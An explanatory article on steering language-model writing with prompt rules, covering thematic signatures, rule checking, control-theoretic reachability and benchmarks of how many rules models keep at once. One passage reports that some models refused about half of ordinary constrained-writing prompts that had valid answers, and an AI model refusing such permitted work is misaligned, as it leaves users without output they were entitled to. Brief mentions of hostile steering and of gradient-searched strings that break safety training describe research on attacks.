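# Controlling what language models write with rules in the prompt, and how far that control reaches

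## What prompt rules, thematic signatures and style imitation are

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Its prompt is all the text it receives before it starts writing, including instructions, examples and earlier conversation. A rule is an explicit statement in the prompt of what the output must or must not contain or do. For example, "Use no more than 300 words" and "nobody in the story forgives anybody" are both rules.

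Rules in the prompt are one of several ways to steer a model. *From Instruction to Output* (Zaib and Alhazmi, 2026), a survey of prompting for text generation, compares prompting with fine-tuning and decoding-level control. Fine-tuning changes the model through further training, which gives more consistent results but requires data and computing time. Decoding-level control adjusts the model's predictions as it generates text, without changing the model. It works for some word and length limits but has little effect on tone or on how a text frames its subject. A prompt rule takes almost no effort to write and can address anything a sentence can express, but no mechanism forces the model to follow it.

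### How a prompt acts on the text

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and the next step begins. If x is the prompt and y is a text of n tokens, the probability of the whole text is a product over the steps t = 1 to n:

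p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, give two formulas for the probability of a text, which differ only in that one includes a control condition. A rule in the prompt is another input that the probabilities depend on. It can make some continuations much likelier and others very rare, but it does not make any of them impossible.

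A small chance of breaking a rule at each moment adds up over a whole story. Suppose the prompt forbids the hero to pay off a debt, and the plot has ten moments where payment would be a natural turn. If the rule cuts the chance of payment to 1% at each moment, the story gets through all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so about one story in ten breaks the rule. The probability of payment also depends on the text already written. Once the hero has received a letter about an inheritance, payment becomes more likely, and the rule has to outweigh that.

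Random token choice is only one reason models break rules. Users can set the software to take the most probable token every time, but that token may still break a rule. Vasileva (2026) ran fifteen models with this setting in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, and they still broke rules.

The formula also doesn't distinguish instructions from other text. After the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, it may treat a list of rules as a passage to continue, perhaps with more rules. Post-training changes this. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) begins its short history with FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model trained on more than 60 tasks, each described in plain language. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of types it had not been trained on. InstructGPT came next and was trained on human demonstrations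 and ratings. People preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an open model, describes a more recent training recipe with three stages. The model learns first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on answers whose correctness can be verified. Some of the training data specifically targets rule-following. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a data table from the Olmo team in which 136,833 of roughly 2.1 million first-stage examples fall under "precise instruction following". The third stage suits a word limit better than a rule that no character may find redemption, because code can check only the word limit.

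Post-training also teaches models to treat text differently according to its source. Chat software wraps each part of the prompt in marker tokens that label it as coming from the system, the user or a tool. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that these markers differ between model families. An application's developer writes the system prompt, which applies to the whole conversation, while user messages come from whoever is typing. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Mid-conversation system messages*, its model Claude treats system text as coming from the application's operator and gives it precedence over user text when the two conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a longer ranking of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, with defaults for anything left unspecified.

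OpenAI calls its ranking both a description and a target, and reasonably does not claim that its models already behave that way. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that eight models followed a rule more than 94% of the time when nothing contradicted it, whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message. When the system prompt and the user's message contradicted each other, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%, depending on the model. One of the eight has no separate system slot, so its template pastes the developer's text into the user's turn. Models learn a tendency to give the system prompt priority, and that tendency works through the same probabilities as everything else in the prompt.

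### Kinds of rule

There is no standard way to sort rules. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) merges several earlier schemes into 7 main and 54 finer categories, and *SEIF* (2026) lists 25 types for "soft" constraints alone. Most rules fall into five broad kinds.

Lexical rules require or ban particular words. One of Zaib and Alhazmi's sample prompts requires a paragraph on web accessibility to include "tactile graphics", "screen reader" and "access barrier". Structural rules govern counts, order and layout. One of Vasileva's prompts, for example, requires exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each. Content rules specify the text's subject or what happens in it, such as an event or outcome. Style rules govern manner, including tone and formality, and both SEIF and *CFBench* (2024) count the manner of a particular author as a subtype.

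A conditional rule is any of these that applies only when a condition is met. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which uses instructions collected from fifty real AI agents, gives the example of requiring the keyword "paper" only if the output exceeds 100 words.

*VCIFBench* (2026), a benchmark for questions about videos, makes a simpler distinction between what a text says and how it says it. This distinction is probably the most important one for fiction, but lexical rules are hard to place on either side of it. A rule that requires the word "mould" puts the word in the text but doesn't necessarily make mould part of the plot.

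Papers define labels such as "content" differently, which can mislead anyone comparing results. Liang and colleagues use "content control" for structure and vocabulary, and put topic under "attribute control" with style and sentiment. In SEIF, "content constraints" require specific terms or symbols. A benchmark may therefore report a high "content" score without testing events or endings.

*Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, adds two distinctions. The first is between requiring and forbidding the same thing, a difference in the rule's operator. The second is between rules that go with what the model would have done anyway and rules that go against it. To label a rule as one or the other, the benchmark runs each task without the rule in nine versions, at least five of which must agree. This produced labels for 287 rules.

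The same worry applies to stories. A feature's base rate is how often it appears without being requested. If half of a model's office stories had a leaking roof anyway, a rule requiring leaks would get credit for many that would have appeared without it.

### Thematic signatures and style imitation

A thematic signature is a short set of rules that fix a text's recurring subjects, motifs, relations and outcomes without reference to anyone's phrasing. (A motif is a concrete detail that gains meaning as it recurs, such as the green light in *The Great Gatsby*; a theme is the more abstract idea it serves.) This is a working definition, since the phrase has no settled technical meaning. It is easily confused with "topic signature", which in language processing means a weighted list of words that tend to accompany a topic. Such a list doesn't specify outcomes, so a story could score highly for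 "debt" whether or not the debt is repaid. *Enriching WordNet concepts with topic signatures* traces the idea of topic signatures to work on text summarisation in the 1990s and reviews several formulas for the weights.

Here is a signature for a short story:

1. The story turns on a debt that nobody can repay.
2. Water damage recurs as a motif.
3. The setting is a workplace.
4. No character finds redemption.
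5. The debt still stands at the end.

All five are content rules. The fifth excludes an ending that the first allows, in which a creditor forgives a debt that nobody can pay.

A topic label constrains a story far less than a thematic signature does. The prompt "Write a story about debt" would allow a comedy in which a rich aunt settles everything at a wedding. The signature rules out that story but still allows very different ones. One story that keeps all five rules could follow a bookkeeper in a flooded laundry, in clipped sentences and the past tense. Another could be a rambling comic monologue by an archivist who owes his employer for a ruined collection, and the two might not share any distinctive phrases.

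Style imitation means asking a model to write like a particular author by naming the author, showing samples or describing the style. The prompt "Write a short story in the style of Ernest Hemingway" names the author without listing any features of his style. The model uses the features its training has associated with the name, which would include short declarative sentences, plain words and a lot of dialogue.

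| Feature of the story | Five-rule signature | "In the style of Ernest Hemingway" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Fixed: a debt beyond repayment | Open, though the name may pull towards war, fishing or drink |
| Relation between characters | Partly fixed: somebody owes somebody | Open |
| Setting | Fixed as a workplace; which one is open | Open, with a similar pull |
| Recurring image | Fixed: water damage | Open |
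| Outcome | Fixed: debt outstanding, nobody redeemed | Open |
| Sentence length and word choice | Open | Fixed by association |
| Dialogue and narration | Open | Fixed by association |
| Length, layout, characters' names | Open | Open |

A feature is "fixed" if the prompt specifies it, whether or not the model complies, and "open" if the prompt leaves it out. The model won't necessarily vary an open feature from story to story, because its defaults fill in whatever the prompt omits. For example, ten stories from the same signature could all have the same narrator's voice, although no rule asked for it.

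Style and theme cannot be perfectly separated. *Estimating the Influence of Sequentially Correlated Literary Properties in Textual Classification* (2024) treats style as an author's linguistic fingerprint and theme as the ideas or subjects a text explores. It says that stylometry, the statistical study of authorship, assumes the two can be separated. But patterns that look like evidence of different authors often follow the subject matter instead, so the paper offers a test for cases where the separation may have failed. Style and theme are likely to affect each other in prompts too. An author's name also brings in that author's favourite subjects, and a thematic signature full of damp and debt will tend to produce a gloomy vocabulary.

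A rule about theme and a request to imitate a style differ sharply in what a reader needs to judge the result. Anyone can tell whether the debt in a story is still unpaid on the last page. To decide whether a page resembles Hemingway, a reader has to compare it with Hemingway's writing and decide which resemblances count.

### Checking and scoring

A program check is code that counts words, searches for a banned string or tests a layout, and it always gives the same result for the same text. A model judge is a language model that is given the text and the rule and classifies whether the text follows the rule. People can judge this too, but Zaib and Alhazmi note that they are slow, expensive and not always consistent. Some checks combine code with a model. To check that an abstract has at least 100 words, for example, Qi and colleagues use a model to find the abstract and code to count its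 words.

Code alone cannot determine whether a text follows any of the five rules in the signature. For the rule about water damage, it could search for "leak" and "stain", but it would miss a swollen ledger and count a stained reputation. A hybrid would do better, with a judge marking the passages that show water damage and code counting them. The redemption rule is harder to check because two careful readers could disagree about whether a clerk who confesses and then changes nothing is redeemed. A tighter rule ("no character makes amends or receives forgiveness") would help more than a better judge would. Large tests of thematic rules nevertheless depend on model judges, which can score too leniently. Kutomanov cites an experiment with ten rules at once in which the judge's score was 0.657 and the program's was 0.213.

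Two scores summarise the verdicts. The per-rule rate is the share of individual rules that the texts keep, and the all-rules rate is the share of texts that keep every one of their rules. For m texts with k rules each, let sᵢⱼ be 1 if text i keeps rule j and 0 if it does not. Then:

per-rule rate = (1/mk) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

all-rules rate = (1/m) Σᵢ ∏ⱼ sᵢⱼ

The product in the second formula is 1 only if every term is 1, so a text that breaks a single rule fails. Qi and colleagues don't count a conditional rule when its condition isn't met.

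Suppose a model writes 100 stories from the five-rule signature and its per-rule rate is 90%. That makes 500 verdicts, 50 of which are for broken rules. If ten stories break all five rules, the other 90 follow every rule and the all-rules rate is 90%. If 50 stories break one rule each, the all-rules rate is 50%. If each rule fails 10% of the time independently of the others, the expected all-rules rate is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

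Vasileva found that program-checked rules fail almost independently of one another. The remaining dependence came from features that several rules share. For example, one wrong sentence count breaks every rule that depends on it. The signature has a similar dependence, because a story in which somebody pays the debt breaks both rule 1 and rule 5. If those two rules always failed together, the expected rate of following all the rules would rise to 0.9⁴, about 66%.

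Multiplying the per-rule success rate is less reliable when that rate is an average over many models. With eight rules, the fifteen models Vasileva tested kept about 41% of individual rules and kept all eight in 5.7% of texts, but multiplying gives less than 0.1% (0.41⁸). The average mixes strong models with weak ones, and the strong ones probably produced most of the texts that kept all eight.

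## Theory: which outputs a prompt can reach

Control theory studies how to bring a system, such as an aircraft on autopilot, into a desired condition by choosing its inputs. Since 2023 several groups have applied it to language models, and *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete treatment of prompting. It examines what prompts can achieve at all, rather than how to find a good one.

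### Prompting as a control problem

A control problem has a state, an input and a measured output. In a conversation with a model, the starting state x₀ is the conversation's opening text, and each later state xₜ is the model's latest answer. The control input uₜ is what the user or developer adds at each turn. The measured output yₜ = h(xₜ) is a number or label that a fixed procedure h, called the readout map, computes from the answer.

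Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants a string of five characters. The model first writes "A string", which has eight. The user gives it the count and asks again, and it writes "Cake", which has four. After one more correction, it writes "Cakes". Here h only counts characters, so the measured outputs are 8, 4 and 5.

The story about an unpayable debt fits the same scheme. The readout map would be a judge that answers yes or no on each of the five rules, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible outputs, and the writer wants the one with five yeses.

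A developer normally sets a system prompt in advance and does not adjust it while the model writes. Engineers call this open-loop control. The exchange about five characters is closed-loop, because each new input depends on the last measurement. According to *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), earlier work that treated prompting as open-loop control gave no guarantees of stability or convergence.

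### Reachable and controllable sets

The reachable set contains every output that some allowed sequence of inputs produces from a given start. If U is the set of allowed inputs, then after t turns it is:

R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give yₜ = y }

A system is controllable on a set of outputs if every starting point can reach all of them. The controllable set is therefore the intersection of the reachable sets of all the starting points. Since one awkward start can remove an output from this intersection, Cheng and colleagues also define a looser version. Let μ(y) be the share of starting points that can reach y. The α-controllable set is:

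Cᵅ = { y : μ(y) ≥ 1 − α }

Their worked example has four starting points: a bare start-of-text marker, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey". The allowed inputs are requests for a sentence of length 1, 2 and so on up to 10. Exactly three of the four starts can reach each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8. Here is one arrangement that fits:

| Starting point | Lengths it can reach |
|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | 2, 3, 5 |
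| "Hi" | 2, 3, 8 |
| "Hello" | 2, 5, 8 |
| "Hey" | 3, 5, 8 |

Each of these lengths has μ = 0.75, so for α = 0.25 the controllable set is {2, 3, 5, 8}. For α = 0 the set is empty, because every length is missing from one row.

Controllability guarantees less than someone writing a system prompt needs. It requires only that for every start x₀ some input u works, and u may differ from start to start. After "Hi", for example, a user might have to ask for six words to get five. A rule in a system prompt is fixed, so the same u has to work from every start. In symbols, controllability is ∀x₀ ∃u, while a system prompt needs ∃u ∀x₀.

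### Estimating the sets by sampling

Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues estimate both sets from samples. If the measured output is continuous, such as a formality score between 0 and 1, they accept an error margin γ and divide the range into bins. Let N be the number of bins or labels, p the smallest probability that counts, and δ the acceptable risk of error. The method runs m conversations from one start, with inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and records the outputs. If

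m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

then with probability at least 1 − δ the recorded outputs, allowing for the margin γ, cover every bin that has probability p or more.

If a bin has probability at least p, the chance that all m samples miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to δ or less and solving for m gives the bound. For ten bins and p = δ = 0.05, the bound is 104 conversations, though about 40 were enough in a check on one model. For the 32 outputs of the debt story, with the same p and δ, it is 126.

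The second bound concerns the number of starting points, k. The method estimates a reachable set for each one and intersects the estimates. If

k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

then with probability at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ, the outputs that the estimate wrongly includes have a total weight under μ of less than ε. Here δ_R is the risk of error in each reachable set, and δ_C is the risk that comes from sampling too few starts. An output that fewer than 1 − α of starts can reach survives k intersections with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ, and the proof turns this into the bound with Markov's inequality.

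For α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, k is 57. The risk δ_R then has to be very small, because it applies to each of the 57 starts. With ten bins and δ_R = 0.0001, each start needs 225 conversations. That makes 12,825 in total and gives an overall confidence of about 94%.

These bounds assume almost nothing about the model, which is their main strength. They hold for any system whose measured output is bounded, including one that only its owner can inspect. But they guarantee less than the words "reachable" and "unreachable" suggest. An output counts as unreachable if the sampled prompts produce it with probability below p, so it can still count as unreachable when a clever prompt produces it, if the sampling would hit that prompt only once in a thousand conversations. An output that turns up in 5% of conversations counts as reachable, which is little use to a writer who wants a rule kept in 95%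 of stories.

The second bound also fails unless α = 0. Cheng and colleagues state that the estimate never leaves out an output that belongs in the α-controllable set, but for larger α it can. In the example with four greetings, intersecting all four rows gives the empty set, although the 0.25-controllable set has four members. If 95% of starts can reach an output and the rest cannot, the output belongs in the set for α = 0.1 but survives 57 intersections only about 5% of the time. A finding that a model is "not controllable" may therefore come from a few bad starting points.

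### The formality experiment

In the main test on language models in *GenCtrl*, the user requested stories of a given formality, such as "25.65% formal". The models were SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters. Another model wrote the conversation openings used as starting points, and a neural network trained to score formality was the readout map. Each conversation ran for up to five turns. If a story missed the requested score, the next user message gave both that score and the story's actual score. The request came either alone or with five example sentences labelled from 0% to 100% formal.

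Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all of them tended to produce formal text. With examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. Five examples and a single turn gave more control over Qwen and Gemma than five turns of feedback without examples, while the feedback gave more control over SmolLM3.

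Feedback also made the models often overshoot the target, even though each correction gives the exact size of the miss. In the sample conversations where Qwen3-4B had examples, it picked the one nearest to the requested score and changed a few words at a time. That took it from 12.27% to 25.24% when the target was 25.65%. When the target was 96.31%, it scored 99.72% and then stayed above 99.6% for four more turns, swapping "at once" for "immediately" and "without delay". The "stories" in these conversations are mostly single sentences, so the experiment is far from testing control over a plot.

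Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without examples in the prompt (over five turns according to their text, one according to a figure caption). Larger models could reach more of the formality range, but the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average on the 0–1 scale. Random output would miss by 0.33, and a system that always wrote text scoring 0.5 would miss by 0.25. The model did vary its formality with the request, but its average error was no better than that of a constant answer.

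Some of this error may come from the scale. A model that has never seen the scorer's output cannot know what kind of text the scorer would rate as 60% formal, and a human writer would have the same trouble. Labelled examples give at least a rough idea of the scale, which may be one reason they helped so much.

Results on one task did not predict results on another. With five examples, Gemma3-4B could reach 80% of string lengths from 1 to 10 but was not fully controllable when asked for an odd or even number. Qwen3-4B produced odd and even numbers perfectly but reached only 7% of the range for average word length, where it tended to write stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat".

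A model that can reach an output may also fail to produce it on request. Two image generators in the same paper could reach every level of colour saturation, but the saturation they produced had a correlation below 0.1 with the level in the prompt. Conversely, SmolLM3-3B usually gave an odd or even number as asked, but it failed from enough starting points to count as uncontrollable.

### Any string, or a readable rule

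Applying controllability to language models goes back to *Taming AI Bots*, by Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023). They asked whether a hostile user could steer a chatbot into any "state of mind". They defined a meaning as a class of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent, even if the sentences share no words. A thematic signature defines a class of stories in much the same way.

*Taming AI Bots* argues that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, "albeit with small probability". It then defines a stronger property, almost certain reachability, and argues that a chatbot restricted to meaningful sentences has it. The argument is mostly deductive, with limited experiments, and rests on assumptions that *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* describes as strong.

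Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took a more experimental approach. They placed a short prompt u in front of a piece of Wikipedia text x₀ and asked whether any prompt of at most k tokens could make a chosen token y come next. A model is k-ε controllable on a set of such pairs if the share of unreachable targets is at most ε:

Pr{ y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀) } ≤ ε

Prompts of up to ten tokens could make the model produce the actual next token in the Wikipedia text at least 97% of the time, and any of the model's own 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens by likelihood, the success rate was 46% with Falcon-7B. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely continuations the most likely.

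Bhargava and colleagues found their prompts by computer search. One of their two algorithms, which other researchers had used to build strings that break safety training, swaps tokens using the model's internal gradients. The search doesn't require the string to make sense, and it is repeated for each pair of text and target. The target is also a single token, and making the next word "debt" doesn't determine whether anybody has paid the debt a thousand words later. The results therefore don't show that the right words can make a model write anything.

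The relation between the two kinds of prompt is easy to write down. If L is the set of readable rules and U the set of all strings, then L is part of U, and so:

R(x₀, L, t) ⊆ R(x₀, U, t)

If no string can produce an output, no readable rule can either, but even when some string works, there may be no readable rule that does the same. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that results showing a successful prompt exists don't describe what it looks like.

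A proof that no prompt can reach an output would also apply to readable rules, but few such proofs exist. Bhargava and colleagues proved one for a single self-attention layer, the component in which a model's tokens exchange information. The existing text pushes the layer's result in some direction. If the part of that push pointing away from the target is larger than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. Here γ depends on the layer's weights and the existing text. The threshold grows with k, so a longer prompt can cancel a larger push. The theorem covers the numbers inside one layer and does not extend to a whole model or to a finished text.

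Prompt length matters for readable prompts too. The prompt "Repeat the following story", followed by the story, is readable and would get a capable model to produce almost any text. But it is useless for control because somebody has to write the story first, so it is more useful to ask which outputs a few short rules can reach.

The evidence here is fairly good for simple features. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested readable instructions at three levels of detail on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one case, the broad instruction was to express autonomy, the narrower one was to show it through self-directed choice, and the narrowest was to use the word "self-authored". A language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 on how well they expressed the concept, how well they followed the task and how fluent they were. On Gemma-2-9B, the combined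 score rose from 0.81 with no steering to about 3.1 with a prompt, and stayed around 3 at all three levels. Methods that change the model's internal activations did much worse at the narrowest level.

Even when a readable prompt exists, people may not find it. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) attributes a user's disappointment to two gaps. The producibility gap is the difference between the best conceivable output and the best the model can make. The steerability gap is the difference between the best the model can make and what the user gets.

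To isolate the steerability gap, researchers generated a picture from an ordinary caption and asked people to recreate it with the same model. A readable prompt could therefore produce the picture, but raters were still dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The main study used image generators, and a smaller one with language models gave similar results.

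### How far a prompt moves a model from its baseline

Reachability is a yes-or-no property. Miehling and colleagues measure instead how far a prompt shifts a model's usual behaviour. They put between one and several statements of principle in the system prompt, such as "It's important to keep very organized and clean", and then asked yes-or-no questions about the same trait. From the answers they estimated a distribution p for the model without steering and a distribution pₖ⁺ with k positive principles. Their steerability index for the positive direction is:

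γₖ⁺ = [ W(p, p̂⁺) − W(pₖ⁺, p̂⁺) ] / W(p̂⁺, p̂⁻)

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The distributions p̂⁺ and p̂⁻ are the two extremes, where every answer points the same way. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the prompt backfired. The index for the negative direction has the same form.

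Suppose a model gives agreeable answers about 80% of the time. If a principle raises that to 90%, the index is roughly (0.2 − 0.1)/1 = 0.1. If the opposite principle lowers it to 30%, the index in that direction is roughly (0.8 − 0.3)/1 = 0.5. The model had much more room to move down than up. Because the formula divides by the whole range, a low score can mean either that the model is hard to steer or that it was already near the limit in that direction.

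Miehling and colleagues tested six small models on 32 traits and found that many baselines were far from neutral. Steering was also uneven, with a single principle moving Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative. Adding principles usually, but not always, increased the movement. This effect is separate from how many rules a model can follow at once.

Later studies that include larger models have mixed results. *CLASH* (2025), a test of high-stakes dilemmas, found that larger models were more steerable overall, while smaller ones were more often easier to steer towards one value than towards the competing one. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political personas, found that longer persona descriptions moved larger models further towards the economic extremes but made no difference to models below 8 billion parameters.

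How easily a prompt can steer a model depends on more than the model's size. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B was easy to steer in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted steering only in English.

Even when a model has no initial preference between two options, a prompt may push it more easily towards one than the other. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found that a model was significantly easier to push in one direction in 44% of the triage decisions where it had no initial preference. Knowing how often a model gives stories happy endings unprompted would therefore not be enough to predict how well it obeys a rule against them.

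*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these studies to ordinary writing. They asked models to rewrite texts with readable requests such as "make this slightly more formal", covering formality, reading difficulty, vocabulary and length. Code scored each rewrite on all four, and the error was the distance between the rewrite and the requested point in that four-dimensional space. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random targets. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429.

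Much of the error came from unrequested changes. Models told to make a text harder to read also made it more formal. Llama's error was 0.535 when the text had to become harder but less formal, or easier but more formal, compared with 0.404 when difficulty and formality had to move in the same direction. More detailed prompts helped a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, get the size of the requested change right, but the unrequested changes remained.

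Chang and colleagues then sampled four rewrites from the 8-billion-parameter model and kept the one with the smallest error. This lowered the median error to 0.404, below that of a single attempt by GPT-4.1. The small model could already produce the better rewrites, but a readable request seldom produced them. Further training on a simpler version of the task, with only formality and reading difficulty, cut the model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119. Without this training, choosing the best of 128 attempts reduced the error only to 0.210.

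### Limits of the guarantees

The guarantees in *GenCtrl* hold only for one choice of inputs, starting points and measure, as Cheng and colleagues state. Their formality result covers requests phrased as percentages, with one fixed wording for the feedback. A different wording would require new samples. Their starting points were conversation openings unrelated to formality. A story is a harder starting point because the text already written may conflict with the rule, as the letter about an inheritance does in the debt story.

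The measure h also matters, because the theory treats it as the definition of the output. If a judge passes a story in which the clerk is plainly redeemed, the guarantee counts that story as following the rule. Measuring many properties at once also takes more work, because the number of bins can grow quickly. Cheng and colleagues suggest using only two bins, such as safe and unsafe. A writer could use "keeps all five rules" and "breaks at least one", but would not learn which rule failed.

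The language models in *GenCtrl* had at most 14 billion parameters and mostly wrote a sentence or less at a time. Reachability improved with size on the tasks where Cheng and colleagues compared sizes, so larger models probably have larger controllable sets. The theorems give no way to calculate how much larger, or to predict from results on a sentence's formality whether a prompt can make a model write a story in which a debt is still unpaid at the end.

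## Program-checked experiments: how many rules hold at once

Program checks cost almost nothing to run, so one experiment can include hundreds of thousands of them. Most experiments that use them vary the number of rules in the prompt and measure how many the model follows.

### From three rules to ten

IFEval, a 2023 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, established the method of checking rules with a program. It has 541 prompts with one to three rules each, from 25 types such as "write more than 400 words". FollowBench (2024) added rules to the same instruction one at a time, up to five. Some of its rules concern content and style, which code cannot check, so it used a language model as a judge.

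Neither benchmark isolates the effect of adding rules. In IFEval, the prompts with three rules involve different writing tasks from the prompts with one. FollowBench has only 17 prompts at each level in its set of mixed rule types, and its scores sometimes rise with the number of rules. To separate the effect of adding rules from differences between tasks, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave each of 216 writing tasks from IFEval between one and ten rules, leaving out combinations that conflict. GPT-4o followed all the rules in 57% of texts with five rules and in 21% with ten.

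GPT-4o's per-rule rate fell much less, from 94% with one rule to 85% with ten, as Kutomanov notes in a review of this research. The two results are consistent, because 0.85¹⁰ is about 0.20. A model can follow each rule fairly reliably and still break at least one in most texts.

### How small failures multiply

For k independent rules with a per-rule rate of p, the expected all-rules rate is pᵏ. To keep all k rules with probability P, a model therefore needs a per-rule rate of:

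p = P^(1/k)

| Rules in the prompt | Per-rule rate for an even chance of keeping all | Per-rule rate for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 87.1% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 96.6% | 99.7% |
| 40 | 98.3% | 99.9% |

With ten rules, a model that breaks each rule once in 15 texts has an even chance of following them all in a given text. For a 95% chance, it can break each rule only about once in 195 texts. With 80 rules, it must follow each rule 99.1% of the time to have an even chance of following them all. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tests five models on 10 to 160 program-checked rules, and by 80 rules almost every text broke at least one.

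The formula treats p as a constant, but in practice p falls as the prompt gets longer. Adding a rule therefore gives the model one more rule to break and also makes it more likely to break the others.

### One to twelve rules, fifteen models

Vasileva measured both effects in the most detailed experiment of this kind. The benchmark has 36 types of rule, and for each prompt a model must write a short text on a given topic while following 1 to 12 of them. One example is an essay about renewable energy with no letter "e", exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight characters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Code checked whether the text followed each rule, which gave 369,753 verdicts across fifteen models.

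Averaged over all the models, the per-rule rate with k rules closely follows this curve:

per-rule rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

In Vasileva's fitted curve, each added rule cuts the rate to 92.2% of its previous value, from 72% for one rule to 41% for eight and 29% for twelve. Vasileva fitted the curve to the results for one to eight rules, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points on average.

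The all-rules rate falls much faster, from 71% with one rule to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. The fitted curve for this rate loses about 31% of its value with each added rule.

The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Per-rule rate, 1 rule | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules | All-rules rate first below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 rules |
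| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 rules |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 rules |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 rules |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 rules |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 rule |

Twelve of the fifteen models fell below a 50% success rate at three rules or fewer. How well a model followed one rule was a poor predictor of how well it followed many. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest success rate with one rule, but when given twelve, it followed fewer than half as many as Llama 3.1 405B, a much older model.

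GPT-5.5 kept all seven rules in fewer than half of its texts, mostly because its per-rule rate fell as the number of rules grew. At its single-rule rate of 98.4%, it would have kept all seven in about 89% of texts (0.984⁷).

### Why 41% does not predict 5.7%

Raising the pooled per-rule rate at eight rules to the eighth power gives an estimate that less than 0.1% of texts follow all eight. This is far too low, partly because the pooled rate averages fifteen very different models. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that, because its per-rule rate of 80.2% gives 17%, while Llama 3.1 405B's rate of 43% gives about 0.1%.

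That still leaves a gap between 1.5% and 5.7%, and the same gap appears within single models. GPT-5.5 kept all six rules in at least half of its texts, but if rules failed independently, the expected share would be 40% (0.858⁶). Claude 4.7 Opus kept all five in at least half, compared with an expected 33% (0.802⁵). Failures must therefore cluster in some texts.

One likely cause is an answer that breaks nearly every rule at once, such as a refusal. Suppose a model gets eight rules per prompt. It refuses half of its prompts, breaking every rule, and keeps each rule 90% of the time in the rest. Its per-rule rate is 45%, so if rules failed independently, it would keep all eight in 0.45⁸, or about 0.2%, of its answers. Its real all-rules rate is half of 0.9⁸, or about 22%. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro behaved similarly, refusing about half of the prompts they failed even though a valid answer existed.

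The mix of easy and hard rules can also contribute, but only if easy rules tend to appear in the same prompts. If each rule were drawn independently from the pool, prompts full of easy rules would be offset by prompts containing a rule that models almost never follow, and the expected all-rules rate would match the simple product. Selection in this benchmark is not fully random, because a filter removes combinations that no text could satisfy, about 82% of candidates at eight rules and 98% at twelve. The remaining prompts may contain more rules that are easy to follow together.

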